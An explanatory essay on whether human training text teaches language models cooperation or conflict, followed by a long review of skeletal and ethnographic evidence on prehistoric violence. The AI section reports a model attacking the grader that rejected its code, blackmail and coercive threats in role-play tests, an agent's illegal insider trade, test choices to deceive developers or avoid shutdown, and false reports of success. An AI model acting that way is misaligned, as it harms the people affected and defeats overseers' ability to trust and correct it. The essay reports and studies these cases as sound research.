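# Does human-generated training data encode cooperation or conflict more strongly?

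## The hope that models learn good values from human text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write from an enormous amount of text, most of it by people. The text includes people's moral judgements as well as their grammar and facts, so some writers on AI safety expect a model to pick up a good deal of human decency from it. Others expect the same text to teach rivalry, deceit and the pursuit of power. They disagree partly about how models learn, but also about what people are like, which is a much older debate. Archaeologists and anthropologists can contribute to it because they have argued for decades over how violent prehistoric life was.

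### How a language model is made

Developers first gather a training corpus of web pages, books, news, forum threads and computer code. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model is given the opening of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure compares the prediction with what the writer wrote and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely next time. After enough rounds of this, the developers have a base model, which is very good at predicting how a text will continue but is not yet an assistant. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists.

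Predicting text well takes more than knowing vocabulary. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story. In one example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that, a model has to represent friendship, ambition and the temptation to put one before the other.

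Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it sample conversations, have people or other AI systems compare its answers, and reward it for completing tasks. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, think this stage mostly picks and refines one of the many characters the base model can play. They are unsure how complete that account is.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained research models, small by commercial standards, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Post-training added 2.15 million sample conversations, or about 4 billion tokens of training, and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The conversations amounted to less than one per cent of the earlier training text. Does post-training create a model's good behaviour, or does it bring out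 something already there?

### The argument for alignment by default

AI alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values that people want it to have. In the 2010s, writers on alignment often imagined a system that pursued only some programmed objective, with superhuman skill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example was a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. The example rests on his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

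In *Alignment By Default?*, an April 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute, Harry Law accepts the thesis as a point of logic but denies that it is a good guide to the machines developers went on to build, which imitate people. Law argues that human language is full of evaluation. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a reply, and someone making an excuse accepts a standard while explaining why they didn't meet it. A model that predicts such exchanges well must represent those relations. Even a forum post declaring that taxes are dumb is useful training data. It encodes no moral philosophy, but a model that reads millions of such judgements learns what people tend to approve of and how they reply to complaints.

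Law suggests that the meaning of words may not be cleanly separable from the norms that govern their use, and that indifference to those norms "may not be possible" for a system whose whole competence lies in applying them. If so, pretraining would give a model what Law calls a normative prior, a rough sense of what people do and of what counts as a reasonable answer. Post-training would then select within that prior, and partial alignment would be the default expectation.

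In 2023, the blogger beren speculated that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn from their culture and tie only loosely to innate drives. If so, a model that learns human language also gets close to human values. But beren also proposed that people regularly act against the values they profess.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that base models predict people's choices in repeated strategic games better than post-trained models do. Law takes this as a sign that pretraining preserves a wide range of human conduct and that post-training narrows it. Law also sees the failures of current models, such as bluffing, cutting corners, flattery and overclaiming, as more like the failings of overworked staff than the schemes of an alien mind.

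Given that resemblance, Law concedes that models "inherit all of us", with our whole moral range, and not only the best of people. Law also admits that a perfect simulator of human morality need not be bound by it, just as an actor who plays saints and villains equally well need not be a saint. Law answers that such a simulator has still internalised the structure that makes post-training work. This is a reasonable retreat from the claim that models behave well by default towards the claim that they are easy to teach to behave well.

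To show that the view is open to refutation, Law names two observations that would count against it:

- Base models turn out to show no difference in their tendency towards human behaviour, however one frames the prompt. That would suggest that pretraining supplies no normative structure.
- Post-training aligns an agent that has never met any human-made material (no language, no demonstrations, no human reward signals) as readily as it aligns a language model. That would suggest that human text contributes little.

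Both would test whether human text matters, not whether it leans towards cooperation or conflict. A model trained only on the memoirs of warlords would easily pass the prompt test, and might well be quicker to teach than an agent trained on no human material. So even if Law is right about how models acquire norms, that doesn't tell us which norms they acquire.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga argues for a bolder version of this hope, in which models learn what is good and bad during pretraining, and a little further training quickly pushes them towards the good. On this view, the mix of cooperation and conflict in the corpus hardly matters as long as the text makes clear which behaviour is good and which is bad. agarriga is "fairly convinced" of this but not certain, and invites counter-evidence.

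### The case that human text teaches conflict

One objection is that natural selection shaped human beings to spread their own genes, so even their cooperation is a form of alliance that each side keeps up only while it benefits. Employer and employee act as though they had each other's interests at heart until one resigns or the other announces layoffs. A grandmother's love may come closest to real devotion, because a woman past menopause no longer has to weigh a child's needs against having more children. A model that learns to imitate people therefore learns greed, laziness, deceit and the pursuit of power, along with people's considerable skill at faking loyalty. An alliance also requires both parties to have something to offer, so it would be a poor basis for dealing with a much more capable machine.

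People who argue this way agree with Law that pretraining gives a model a deep understanding of human values, but they deny that this understanding will make the model act for anyone else's good. They propose adding a very large amount of synthetic text, perhaps a trillion tokens, to the corpus. This text would describe AI systems that care only about human welfare, while the descriptions of people would remain truthful.

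The argument is weakest where it infers motives from genes. Natural selection may explain why parents love their children, but that doesn't make their love a calculation. A friend who gives something up to help is still helping, whatever made such friendships common among our ancestors. Models are also trained on what people wrote, not on their genes, and people have written a great deal in praise of sacrifice.

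The other objection is about culture and doesn't depend on a theory of human nature. News favours conflict over cooperation, advertising presents consumption as success, and entertainment glorifies zero-sum contests. Powerful groups write more and are written about more favourably. A corpus drawn from the internet would then carry the values of hierarchy and domination, and the widespread fear that AI will dominate people might be a projection of the values of those who build it. Those who hold this view want developers to repair the corpus before training, because they doubt that later correction can undo what a model has learned.

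This is a plausible account of what gets attention, but the evidence for it is narrower than the claim. The evidence is mostly of skewed representation, such as image collections full of racist caricatures and image generators that draw white faces better than others. These findings show that the data contain prejudice, which is a serious problem, but they do not show that zero-sum competition outweighs cooperation across a corpus that also includes recipes, repair manuals, condolence letters and forum threads in which strangers help one another fix printers.

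### Knowing values, acting on them, and keeping to them under pressure

Much of the dispute comes from treating three separate claims as one: that a model has learned what humans value, that it acts on those values when nothing in particular pushes it toward or away from them, and that it still acts on them when a deadline, threat or reward pushes against them. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

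Leading models are good at recognising which value an action expresses. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible actions for each, with every action expressing one of ten basic values, such as benevolence, security or power. When they named a value and asked four leading models to pick the matching action out of four, the models were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average. Two human experts were right 91.3 per cent of the time on a small sample.

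The researchers then compared the values models say they hold with the choices they make. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values, and separately let them choose freely among the actions. The two profiles correlated at only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the 47 people whose answers they analysed, the correlation was 0.41. Choosing an option in a quiz is a very limited form of action, and all ten models had completed their training, so the result cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Still, it should discourage anyone from inferring how a model or a person will act from the values they profess.

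The two camps disagree most sharply about how models behave under pressure, because they look at the same incidents. The Cosmos Institute essay lists several from Anthropic's own report on Mythos, a model the company described in April 2026. When another model grading its code rejected a submission, Mythos tried to attack the grader. In a test where it played a company executive, it threatened to cut off a dependent customer's supply to control prices. Law also cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to desperation. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model resorted to blackmail more often. The researchers trace such patterns largely to pretraining.

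Law thinks models inherit this behaviour from people, and that the remedies are the ones that work on people: clearer instructions, better review, and incentives for honest reports of failure. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more worried. *Monday AI Radar 22*, a newsletter that covered both arguments, quotes Greenblatt's view that present misalignment, mostly laziness, overeagerness and false reports of success, would end in catastrophe if nobody fixed it. Both views can be true, because explaining a behaviour by its human origin doesn't make it any safer. That would apply to blackmail, if desperate people resort to it and models learn desperation from people.

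agarriga reads another case more generously. In a simulation, a trading agent running on ChatGPT received a tip about a coming merger, along with messages from colleagues that everyone was counting on it, and bought the shares illegally. agarriga thinks the model inferred, correctly, what its employers wanted, and cites a finding that firm instructions for or against such conduct move the rate to nearly 100 or nearly 0 per cent. That is reassuring about obedience. It is less reassuring about values, since a trader with a settled objection to fraud would not need the instruction.

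### From past conduct to a finished model

The claim that human history makes AI safe, or dangerous, needs a chain of inferences, and each link can fail separately.

1. People behaved in certain ways. Skeletons, the reports of anthropologists and later official records allow estimates of how often they killed one another, and the estimates get shakier further back.
2. Their behaviour reveals a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Here the circumstances can mislead. A band that never fights may be gentle, or may have no neighbours. Two groups that would both prefer peace may fight because each fears that the other will strike first, a situation known as a Hobbesian trap.
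3. The disposition shows up in writing. But writers select: a massacre gets a chronicle, and an ordinary day of sharing food gets nothing. The chronicler may also deplore the massacre.
4. A base model learns from the writing. It learns to continue the chronicle and the lament alike, and the prompt largely determines which one comes out.
5. The finished model keeps what the base model learned. Post-training can strengthen it, bury it or replace it.

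Researchers disagree about that last link. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) attributes models' cooperative dispositions to each company's post-training, and only their skill at strategic reasoning to the text they share. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) presents evidence that the models developers use to score answers during post-training inherit preferences from the base models they are built on. Gains in AI capability also increasingly come from post-training, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Where that training rewards finished tasks, human text has less influence on the resulting model, and Law's argument applies less, because it concerns systems that learn by predicting human writing.

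For most of our species' existence, people lived as mobile foragers, hunter-gatherers who moved camp often, stored little food and had no formal rulers. They had no police or courts, so people on both sides of the debate about the origins of war cite them as evidence of what humans are like without a state to restrain them. On the deep-roots view, war was part of human evolution before farming, perhaps for long enough that selection favoured both loyalty to one's own group and hostility to outsiders. On the shallow-roots view, war arose recently, with settlement and hierarchy, and cooperation is more plausibly natural.

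The evidence about prehistoric violence is less directly relevant to AI than either side tends to assume. Prehistoric people left no writing, so their conduct can influence a language model only through dispositions that later, literate people inherited from them or through what modern authors say about them. A peaceful Stone Age would be good news about human nature, but it would leave open how training on mostly recent web pages affects a model.

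### What "more strongly" could mean

Human text could encode cooperation or conflict "more strongly" in amount, approval or effect. Amount is how much of the text depicts people helping one another and how much depicts them fighting or cheating. Approval is whether the text endorses what it depicts, since a war novel may fill 600 pages with killing and condemn all of it. Effect is how much a given kind of text changes what a model does. The hope that models learn good values from human text depends on effect. Amount and approval are easier to measure, but several experiments suggest that they predict effect poorly.

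Tice and colleagues tested the effect of training text directly, using text about AI systems rather than people. They gave base models the role of an AI assistant in thousands of scenarios, each with one well-behaved option and one misaligned option, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on an ordinary corpus chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI, which made up around one per cent of the training text, lowered that rate to 9 per cent, while adding the same quantity about badly behaved AI raised it only to 51 per cent. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate from 45 per cent to 31, though the filter used to do this flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The added documents described situations like those in the test, but the rate still fell from 40 per cent to 6 on questions with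 no matching documents.

Descriptions of people in training text can also affect how a model treats them. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) further trained copies of one finished model on different sets of documents about how people use AI assistants. The tasks were the same in every set, but the users' predominant motive varied, from helping others in one to exploiting them in another. The models then played a game in which a player can send part of $10 to a partner, who receives three times the amount and may return some of it. When the partner was a person with a record of exploiting others, the model trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents on average. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, so the distrust it had learned was specific to people. Its stated beliefs about users began to shift when such documents made up only one per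 cent of the training text.

Post-training can also exaggerate imbalances in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, post-trained base models on survey answers in which two social groups disagreed, varying each group's share of the examples from 0% to 100%. When the models answered directly, on questions that the training had covered, they agreed with the majority group at a higher rate than its share of the examples. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of this exaggeration. A modest lead for cooperative or hostile answers in the post-training data could therefore become a large one in the model's answers.

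Training on more toxic text can even lead to a less toxic final model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The more 4chan text a base model was trained on, the more toxic its own writing became. But it also formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which gave the researchers a clearer target to suppress. After they suppressed it, the models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text wrote less toxic text than those trained on none.

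## How often prehistoric people killed one another

Skeletons are the most direct evidence of how often people killed one another before writing existed. Archaeologists have examined thousands of prehistoric skeletons for wounds and found more violence than a peaceful Stone Age would imply, but less than the highest popular estimates. However, nearly all of these skeletons come from the last 14,000 years of our species' roughly 300,000-year existence.

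### How archaeologists recognise a killing

Living bone repairs itself, so a dent in a skull with smooth, healed edges means the person survived the blow. Fresh bone is moist and slightly elastic, so it tends to break with bevelled edges and cracks that spread from the point of impact, often with splinters still attached, whereas old, dry bone shatters and leaves rough edges. An unhealed break in fresh bone therefore happened around the time of death and may have killed the person.

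Deciding whether another person caused an injury takes more judgement. Archaeologists look for fractures high on the skull, where falls seldom cause them, and for breaks in the ulna, the forearm bone that takes the impact when someone raises an arm to protect their face. A stone point lodged in a vertebra is stronger evidence, although a hunting companion's stray arrow could leave the same wound.

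Many killings leave no trace on the skeleton. Only 68 per cent of present-day victims of fatal assault have bone injuries, according to research cited in *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (Mole, Sealy and colleagues, 2024). Arrow wounds are even harder to detect, since only about one in three had hit bone in a study of nineteenth-century cases. In *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023) infer that about half of all bodily injuries from the European Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, can no longer be seen.

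Some soft tissue survives on about a fifth of the bodies in the Atacama Desert in northern Chile, which gives archaeologists a rare chance to check for wounds that skeletons don't show. Standen, Santoro and colleagues (2023), in *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast*, examined 288 adults from 20 burial sites there. Among the 136 from the earliest period, three men had fatal wounds. One had a stone point in his spine, another had four holes through the flesh of his chest, each about as wide as a harpoon, and the third still had a whole harpoon in his chest. Neither chest wound had marked the bones. With only the skeletons, archaeologists would probably have missed the man with the four holes and might have taken the harpoon for a grave offering.

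Researchers also overlook visible wounds. San Juan ante Portam Latinam, a rock shelter in northern Spain, held the remains of at least 338 people who died between about 3380 and 3000 BC. Earlier researchers had recorded six injuries that are still classed as unhealed. Fernández-Crespo, Ordoño and colleagues (2023) re-examined the bones for *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe based on expanded skeletal evidence* and counted 65. They found that 10.1 per cent of the people had an unhealed injury, and they think the true number of casualties was much higher because dozens of loose arrowheads in the shelter had damage consistent with impact.

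That correction also affects a table of skull injuries from six regions that Fibiger and colleagues had published earlier the same year. Their figure for northern Spain, 0.5 per cent with unhealed wounds, came from the old work on this shelter. The new count would raise it to about 9 per cent, and the average across the six regions from 3.2 per cent to nearly 5.

Other errors make killing look more common than it was. Archaeologists can mistake accidental injuries, or skulls cracked by soil pressure, for evidence of murder. Burial customs may also distort the sample in either direction, because people may have left murdered enemies unburied or thrown them together into a pit that archaeologists are especially likely to find and write about.

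### Keeley's and Pinker's estimates

In the decades after the Second World War, many anthropologists played down the evidence of war in stateless societies. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley attacked this habit in *War Before Civilization* (1996). He concluded that war was common and very destructive in most small-scale societies, and that only 12 of the 90 societies in one sample fought rarely or never. Some small bands of nomadic hunter-gatherers were among the exceptions.

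The psychologist Steven Pinker took much of the prehistoric evidence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) from Keeley. The book gives two averages for the share of deaths caused by violence, 15 per cent for skeletons from 21 archaeological sites and 14 per cent for a handful of hunter-gatherer societies that anthropologists described in recent times. The two are easy to confuse, and readers often remember from the book that about 15 per cent of prehistoric people died by violence.

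The most thorough criticism of both figures is *Violence Before Agriculture*, a 2022 report that Thomson and Halstead wrote as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Neither of them is an archaeologist, but Philip Thomson, who did most of the work, has a master's degree in anthropology. They had specialists and Pinker review the report.

All 21 of Pinker's archaeological sites are multiple burials, which makes massacres more likely to appear in the sample. At the deadliest site, Crow Creek in North America, the dead were farmers killed in a massacre. Only three of the sites date from the Palaeolithic, which ended about 11,700 years ago. The sample of recent hunter-gatherers includes the Ache and the Hiwi of South America, but most of the war deaths recorded for those two peoples came in conflicts with outsiders from state societies who were moving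 onto their land.

Some of this criticism applies more to Pinker's readers than to Pinker. His book compares life with and without a state, so its sample rightly includes farmers who had no state. But many others have used the figures to estimate how violent people were before farming, and that estimate should exclude farmers.

### Why a share of deaths is not a rate

Skeletons yield a share: out of everyone who died, the percentage whom somebody killed. Modern crime and war statistics usually give a rate, the number of killings per 100,000 living people per year. To get from one to the other, one needs to know how many people died each year of any cause:

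violent death rate = share of deaths from violence × overall death rate

Nobody knows the death rate of prehistoric people, so Thomson and Halstead use mortality figures that Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan compiled for five recent hunter-gatherer societies. The middle value was 3,001 deaths per 100,000 people per year, or about 3 per cent of the population. If 14 per cent of those deaths were killings, the violent death rate was 0.14 × 3,000, or 420 per 100,000 a year. The most violent cities in the world today have murder rates of around 100 per 100,000 a year.

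The share of deaths caused by killing and the yearly rate of killing can rank societies in opposite orders. Suppose that in one society 3,000 of every 100,000 people die each year and 4 per cent of those deaths are killings, which makes 120 killings. In a healthier society, 1,000 of every 100,000 die each year and 8 per cent of the deaths are killings, which makes 80. The share is twice as high in the healthier society, mainly because fewer people die of other causes, yet a person there is a third less likely to be killed in any given year. Comparisons between prehistoric foragers and modern populations therefore need rates.

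The same formula can help identify errors in published figures. For the Murngin of northern Australia, one source gives a rate of 330 killings per 100,000 people a year, and another gives killings as roughly 21 per cent of all deaths. Both figures can be right only if the overall death rate was 1,586 per 100,000, which would mean a life expectancy of about 63. Thomson and Halstead find this implausible for hunter-gatherers who fought so much, and they use a lower share.

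### A lower estimate for the time before farming

In 2016 José María Gómez and colleagues published a much larger collection of evidence in *Nature*, covering killing within species across the mammals and human skeletons from many periods. On average, members of the same species cause 0.3 per cent of mammal deaths. The share is higher among primates, and the researchers predicted about 2 per cent for humans from our place in the family tree. They inferred this figure from related species rather than by counting human victims. It is also a share of deaths, and Thomson and Halstead suspect that Gómez and colleagues made too little allowance for how long humans live.

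Thomson and Halstead reanalysed the human part of this collection. Their main change was to sort the skeletons by how people got their food. Gómez and colleagues had put most of the Jomon, a hunter-gatherer culture in Japan, in the same category as early farmers. After consulting a Jomon specialist, Thomson and Halstead moved 1,559 of these skeletons to the pre-agricultural group. They also moved 7,342 skeletons from California and the Arctic. They ended up with 13,732 pre-agricultural skeletons, of which 265 (1.9 per cent) had signs of a violent death.

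They then tried to account for undetected killings, guessing that 20 per cent of killings never left a detectable mark and that, for most of the sample, 30 per cent of the marks left by the rest had since disappeared. Archaeologists would then recognise 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, of all killings. Dividing 1.9 per cent by 0.56 gives 3.4 per cent of deaths. At the borrowed death rate, this is about 103 killings per 100,000 people a year, roughly a quarter of the 420 that Pinker's 14 per cent implies.

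The paper acknowledges that "a lot of it is guesswork". Its lowest corrections for this period would put the rate at about 70, and its highest at about 165. It argues for a modest correction partly on the grounds that all 34 people in a Neolithic mass grave at Talheim in Germany had fatal injuries, which would be unlikely if killings often left no mark. But Fibiger and colleagues report that some of the Talheim dead had no visible injuries, and that only around half of the victims in such mass graves have any. If archaeologists can recognise half of all killings, the estimate rises to about 115. That is close enough to the original estimate to suggest that the correction is roughly right, although one of the arguments for it is weak.

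The comparison with Pinker also depends on which of his averages one uses. His 14 per cent average comes from anthropologists' reports, so it needs no correction for wounds that leave no mark on bone, but his 15 per cent average comes from skeletons and does need one. Thomson and Halstead calculate that applying the same corrections they used would raise the 15 per cent to about 25 per cent, or about 750 killings per 100,000 people a year. Their own estimate is about a seventh of that.

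A few regions and sites strongly affect the result. About 52 per cent of the pre-agricultural skeletons come from central California, where only 1.2 per cent had signs of a violent death. Leaving California out would raise the measured share from 1.9 to 2.7 per cent and the estimated rate to around 145. The rate would still be far below 420, so the case for a lower estimate than Pinker's does not depend on the Californian skeletons.

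### Massacres and peaceful cemeteries

An average of 100 killings per 100,000 people a year could reflect steady, low-level murder everywhere, or long peaceful periods with occasional mass killings. The skeletons suggest a good deal of the latter, since four sites account for 37 per cent of all the victims in Thomson and Halstead's pre-agricultural sample.

Jebel Sahaba, in the Nile valley in Sudan, is the best-known site of prehistoric violence. People there lived by hunting, fishing and gathering at least 13,400 years ago and used the same burial grounds over a long period. In the older counts that Thomson and Halstead use, 25 of 98 skeletons had signs of lethal violence, almost three quarters of the violent deaths in their Palaeolithic sample. In 2021 Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined the 61 people from the main cemetery and found that 41 had at least one injury, healed or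 unhealed. They identified more than 100 injuries that earlier researchers had missed. Some of the dead had both healed and fresh wounds, so Crevecoeur's team concluded that the violence came in repeated episodes and rejected the older idea of a single battle.

Jebel Sahaba is often described as the earliest clear evidence of war, but some evidence of violence is older. A skeleton from Wadi Kubbaniya in Egypt, about 20,000 years old, has both healed and unhealed injuries, though one skeleton is not enough to tell whether a group was involved.

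Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, dates from around 10,000 years ago. Excavators found the remains of 27 people there and reported lethal injuries on ten of the 12 complete enough to examine. Thomson and Halstead call it the only readily identifiable massacre in their pre-agricultural sample. Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues argue that some of the injuries came from damage after burial, not from blows. If they are right about enough of them, it is much less certain that a massacre took place. The overall average would hardly change, because the ten victims are only about 4 per cent of the total.

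At Ofnet in Germany, someone arranged 34 skulls in a cave. Only 16 have injuries that count as lethal, although the setting makes it likely that all 34 people died violently. Indian Knoll in Kentucky has 48 victims, the most of the four sites, but they are spread among 880 skeletons in cemeteries used for a long time.

Other cemeteries contain few or no known victims of violence. At Muge in Portugal, archaeologists have found no victims of lethal violence among 308 hunter-gatherers. Of 2,582 Jomon skeletons from a span of about 9,000 years, 23 (0.9 per cent) had signs of a violent death. In a later article for the magazine Works in Progress, Halstead and Thomson estimate from this a rate of about 30 killings per 100,000 people a year. Their general average of about 100 allows for wounds that leave no mark on bone, but their Jomon figure does not. With the same correction, the Jomon rate would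 be nearer 50, which is still low for the period.

### What changed with farming

The clearest difference in the evidence is between farmers and foragers. In Thomson and Halstead's sample, 646 of 12,477 early farmers (5.2 per cent) had signs of a violent death, compared with 1.9 per cent of the foragers. After correction, the farmers' share is 9.2 per cent. Poor preservation cannot easily explain the gap, because the forager skeletons from the last 11,700 years are on average slightly more recent than the farmers'.

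Massacres explain part of the difference between farmers and foragers. Eight sites, some of them disputed, account for 41 per cent of the farmers' violent deaths. Without those victims, the farmers' share would be about 3.1 per cent, still higher than the foragers'. The result depends more on how one classifies the Basketmaker people of the American Southwest, who moved gradually from foraging to growing maize. At three of their sites, 123 of 199 skeletons had signs of a violent death. Thomson and Halstead count the Basketmakers as farmers because they depended heavily on maize. Counting them as foragers would reduce the farmers' share from 2.7 times the foragers' to about 1.5 times.

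European skulls show a similar pattern. Fibiger and colleagues collected data on 2,363 Neolithic skulls from Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden. The proportion with any injury, healed or not, ranged from 7.4 per cent in France to 16.9 per cent in Denmark. The nearest comparable figure for the hunter-gatherers who lived in Europe just before farming is 46 skull injuries among roughly 2,000 people, or 2.3 per cent. That figure exaggerates the contrast, because many of those 2,000 burials consist of fragments and nobody knows how many had a surviving skull. Fibiger and colleagues reply that British Neolithic remains are also in poor condition and still have much higher injury rates.

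The farmers stand out most for the killing of whole communities. Towards 5000 BC, near the end of central Europe's first farming culture, attackers wiped out settlements at Talheim and Schöneck-Kilianstädten in Germany and at Asparn/Schletz in Austria, killing men, women and children. Young women are scarce among the dead at all three sites, so the attackers probably took them captive. But such massacres seem to be absent from most of that culture's history, and its ordinary cemeteries contain few people with lethal wounds.

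Farming may have increased violence for several plausible reasons. Mobile foragers can walk away from a quarrel, while farmers who flee lose their houses, fields and stored food. Those stores are also worth stealing. Land and livestock pass from parents to children, so inequality can grow over generations, and wealthy men can support several wives while others have none. Fibiger and colleagues think this combination encouraged raids and the abduction of women.

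Deadly violence may also have increased among people who remained foragers. On the Atacama coast, people lived mainly from the sea for 10,000 years. The proportion of adults with any injury from violence barely changed, from 25 per cent in the earliest period (about 10,000 to 4,000 years ago) to 21 per cent in the next (about 3,000 to 1,500 years ago). But the proportion with fatal injuries rose from 2 per cent to 7.3 per cent, and it stayed at a similar level in the last centuries before Europeans arrived. By the time of the increase, some people in nearby valleys were growing crops, and llama caravans were bringing in valuable goods. Standen and colleagues cannot rule out conflict with the farmers. But chemical traces in the teeth and bones suggest that few of the people buried on the coast, injured or not, were outsiders, so much of the violence was probably between local groups. The increase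 is based on only nine deaths, three in the earlier period and six in the later.

On the Swedish island of Gotland, some people lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering while others in the region farmed. Twelve of 116 adults there had skull injuries, about the same proportion as among European farmers, although only one injury was fatal. In southern Africa, known cases of violence among hunter-gatherers cluster around the arrival of sheep and cattle, a little over 2,000 years ago. Mole and colleagues doubt that this is a coincidence, though population growth along the coast may have contributed. Such cases suggest that foragers' risk of violence depended partly on their neighbours, which makes it harder to learn about the time before farming from foragers who lived after it began.

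### Foragers, farmers and the twentieth century

Thomson and Halstead put all their estimates on one scale. They took the figures for recent societies from anthropologists' reports and chose only foragers who seemed reasonable models for people before farming.

| Population | Killings per 100,000 people a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers before farming | 103 | 13,732 skeletons, corrected |
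| Recent mobile foragers | 124 | median of eight societies |
| Early farmers | 277 | 12,477 skeletons, corrected |
| Recent subsistence farmers | 595 | median of small-scale societies |
| World, twentieth century | 75 | war and genocide, plus a guess for homicide |
| World, 2000–2019 | 8 | homicide and battle deaths |

The two forager figures are close, which is mildly reassuring because they come from different kinds of evidence. But they are not fully independent, since the skeletal figure relies on the death rate of recent foragers.

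Rates in the eight societies vary widely around the median of 124, from 6.6 for the Hadza of Tanzania to 330 for the Murngin. Halstead and Thomson's magazine article compares the Hadza rate favourably with that of the United States, but the comparison does not hold. The article's footnote attributes the 6.6 to a finding that 3.2 per cent of Hadza deaths were violent, which at the usual death rate would be about 96 killings per 100,000 a year. The full report attributes it to a different study, which counted only Hadza killed by other Hadza and left out anyone killed by neighbouring groups. The figure may be a fair estimate of violence among the Hadza, but it is not their total risk of being killed.

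In *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, Pinker (2022) welcomed the report and accepted that it lowers the estimates. But he argued that it confirms the main claim of *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, because every stateless group in the table has a higher rate than the twentieth century, and a far higher one than the twenty-first. He took this as support for Thomas Hobbes's theory that governments reduce violence among the people they rule.

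The numbers strongly support Pinker for farmers without a state, but the margin by which foragers before farming exceed the twentieth century is too small to rely on. With the lowest plausible correction for invisible wounds, the foragers' rate would be about 70, slightly below the twentieth century's 75. The 75 is also rough. About 60 of it represents deaths from war and genocide, and the rest is a guess because Thomson and Halstead could find no worldwide homicide figures for the whole century.

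Differences in medical care also make the comparison harder. Anthony Harris and colleagues estimated in 2002 that the United States would have had three to five times as many murders if the treatment of injuries had not improved since 1960. Many people who survived an attack in the twentieth century would have died of the same wound in a forager camp. Foragers could therefore have had a higher death rate than people in the twentieth century without attacking one another more often.

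The contrast with the present century is much more certain. Even with no correction for wounds that leave no mark on bone, the forager skeletons imply almost 60 killings per 100,000 people a year, about seven times the rate for 2000 to 2019. But two decades is a short period, and one major war could raise the average.

### The missing 280,000 years

Claims about how violence shaped human evolution need evidence from long before farming, but the sample has little. Only 154 of the 13,732 pre-agricultural skeletons are known to be older than 14,000 years. Most of those are from Europe, and none are from sub-Saharan Africa, where our species spent most of its history. Two of the 154, or 1.3 per cent, had signs of a violent death. A larger correction for decay raises the rate to 3.2 per cent, much like the figure for later foragers, but two more victims would double it.

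The archaeologist Virginia Estabrook avoided some of the problems of preservation by measuring how many of the injuries found by European archaeologists were fatal, rather than how many skeletons had injuries. The proportion was 9 per cent for the Middle Palaeolithic (about 300,000 to 50,000 years ago), 19 per cent for the Upper Palaeolithic that followed, and 48 per cent for the hunter-gatherers who came after the Ice Age. Earlier fights may have more often ended without a death, as quarrels within a group tend to. Thomson and Halstead accept that their own figures for the Palaeolithic may therefore be too high.

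Art offers a weaker hint in the same direction. Cave paintings from Ice Age Europe show many animals but no undisputed scene of people fighting one another. There is also no clear skeletal evidence of war before Jebel Sahaba. Few bodies have been found from this long period, so the lack of evidence is compatible both with a mostly peaceful Palaeolithic and with regular small raids that killed one or two people at a time and left them where no archaeologist has looked.

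## What ethnographic records say about war among hunter-gatherers

Few skeletons survive from most of prehistory, so researchers also study foragers recent enough to have been described in writing. An ethnography is a written account of a people's way of life, usually by an anthropologist who lived with them, though missionaries and colonial officials wrote some of the older ones. These accounts leave little doubt that most of the hunter-gatherer societies they describe went to war at least occasionally. It is much harder to establish how often. For mobile foragers in particular, researchers have reached very different answers depending on which accounts they chose and how they read them.

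### How an ethnography becomes a data point

To compare many societies, researchers have to reduce each one to a few categories or numbers. They first decide which societies to include, then choose which texts to trust, since a well-studied people may have a dozen accounts from different periods. Finally, they code the texts by assigning what they describe to categories fixed in advance, such as "war every year" or "one killer, one victim".

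Suppose an ethnographer writes that old men remember raiding the people across the river. A coder who rates how often each society went to war might enter "occasionally". A coder who lists killings would enter nothing, because the sentence mentions none. A coder who records conditions at the time of the ethnographer's visit might enter "no war", because colonial police had stopped the raids 40 years earlier.

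Surveys that rate whole societies have usually found war in almost all of them. The anthropologist Luke Glowacki cites two in *The controversial origins of war and peace* (2024). Quincy Wright reported in 1942 that 92 per cent of 216 societies had war, and Carol Ember reported in 1978 that 90 per cent of foragers had war more often than "rarely or never". Neither percentage measures how many people died, and a society with only a few small raids could count as having war in Wright's survey.

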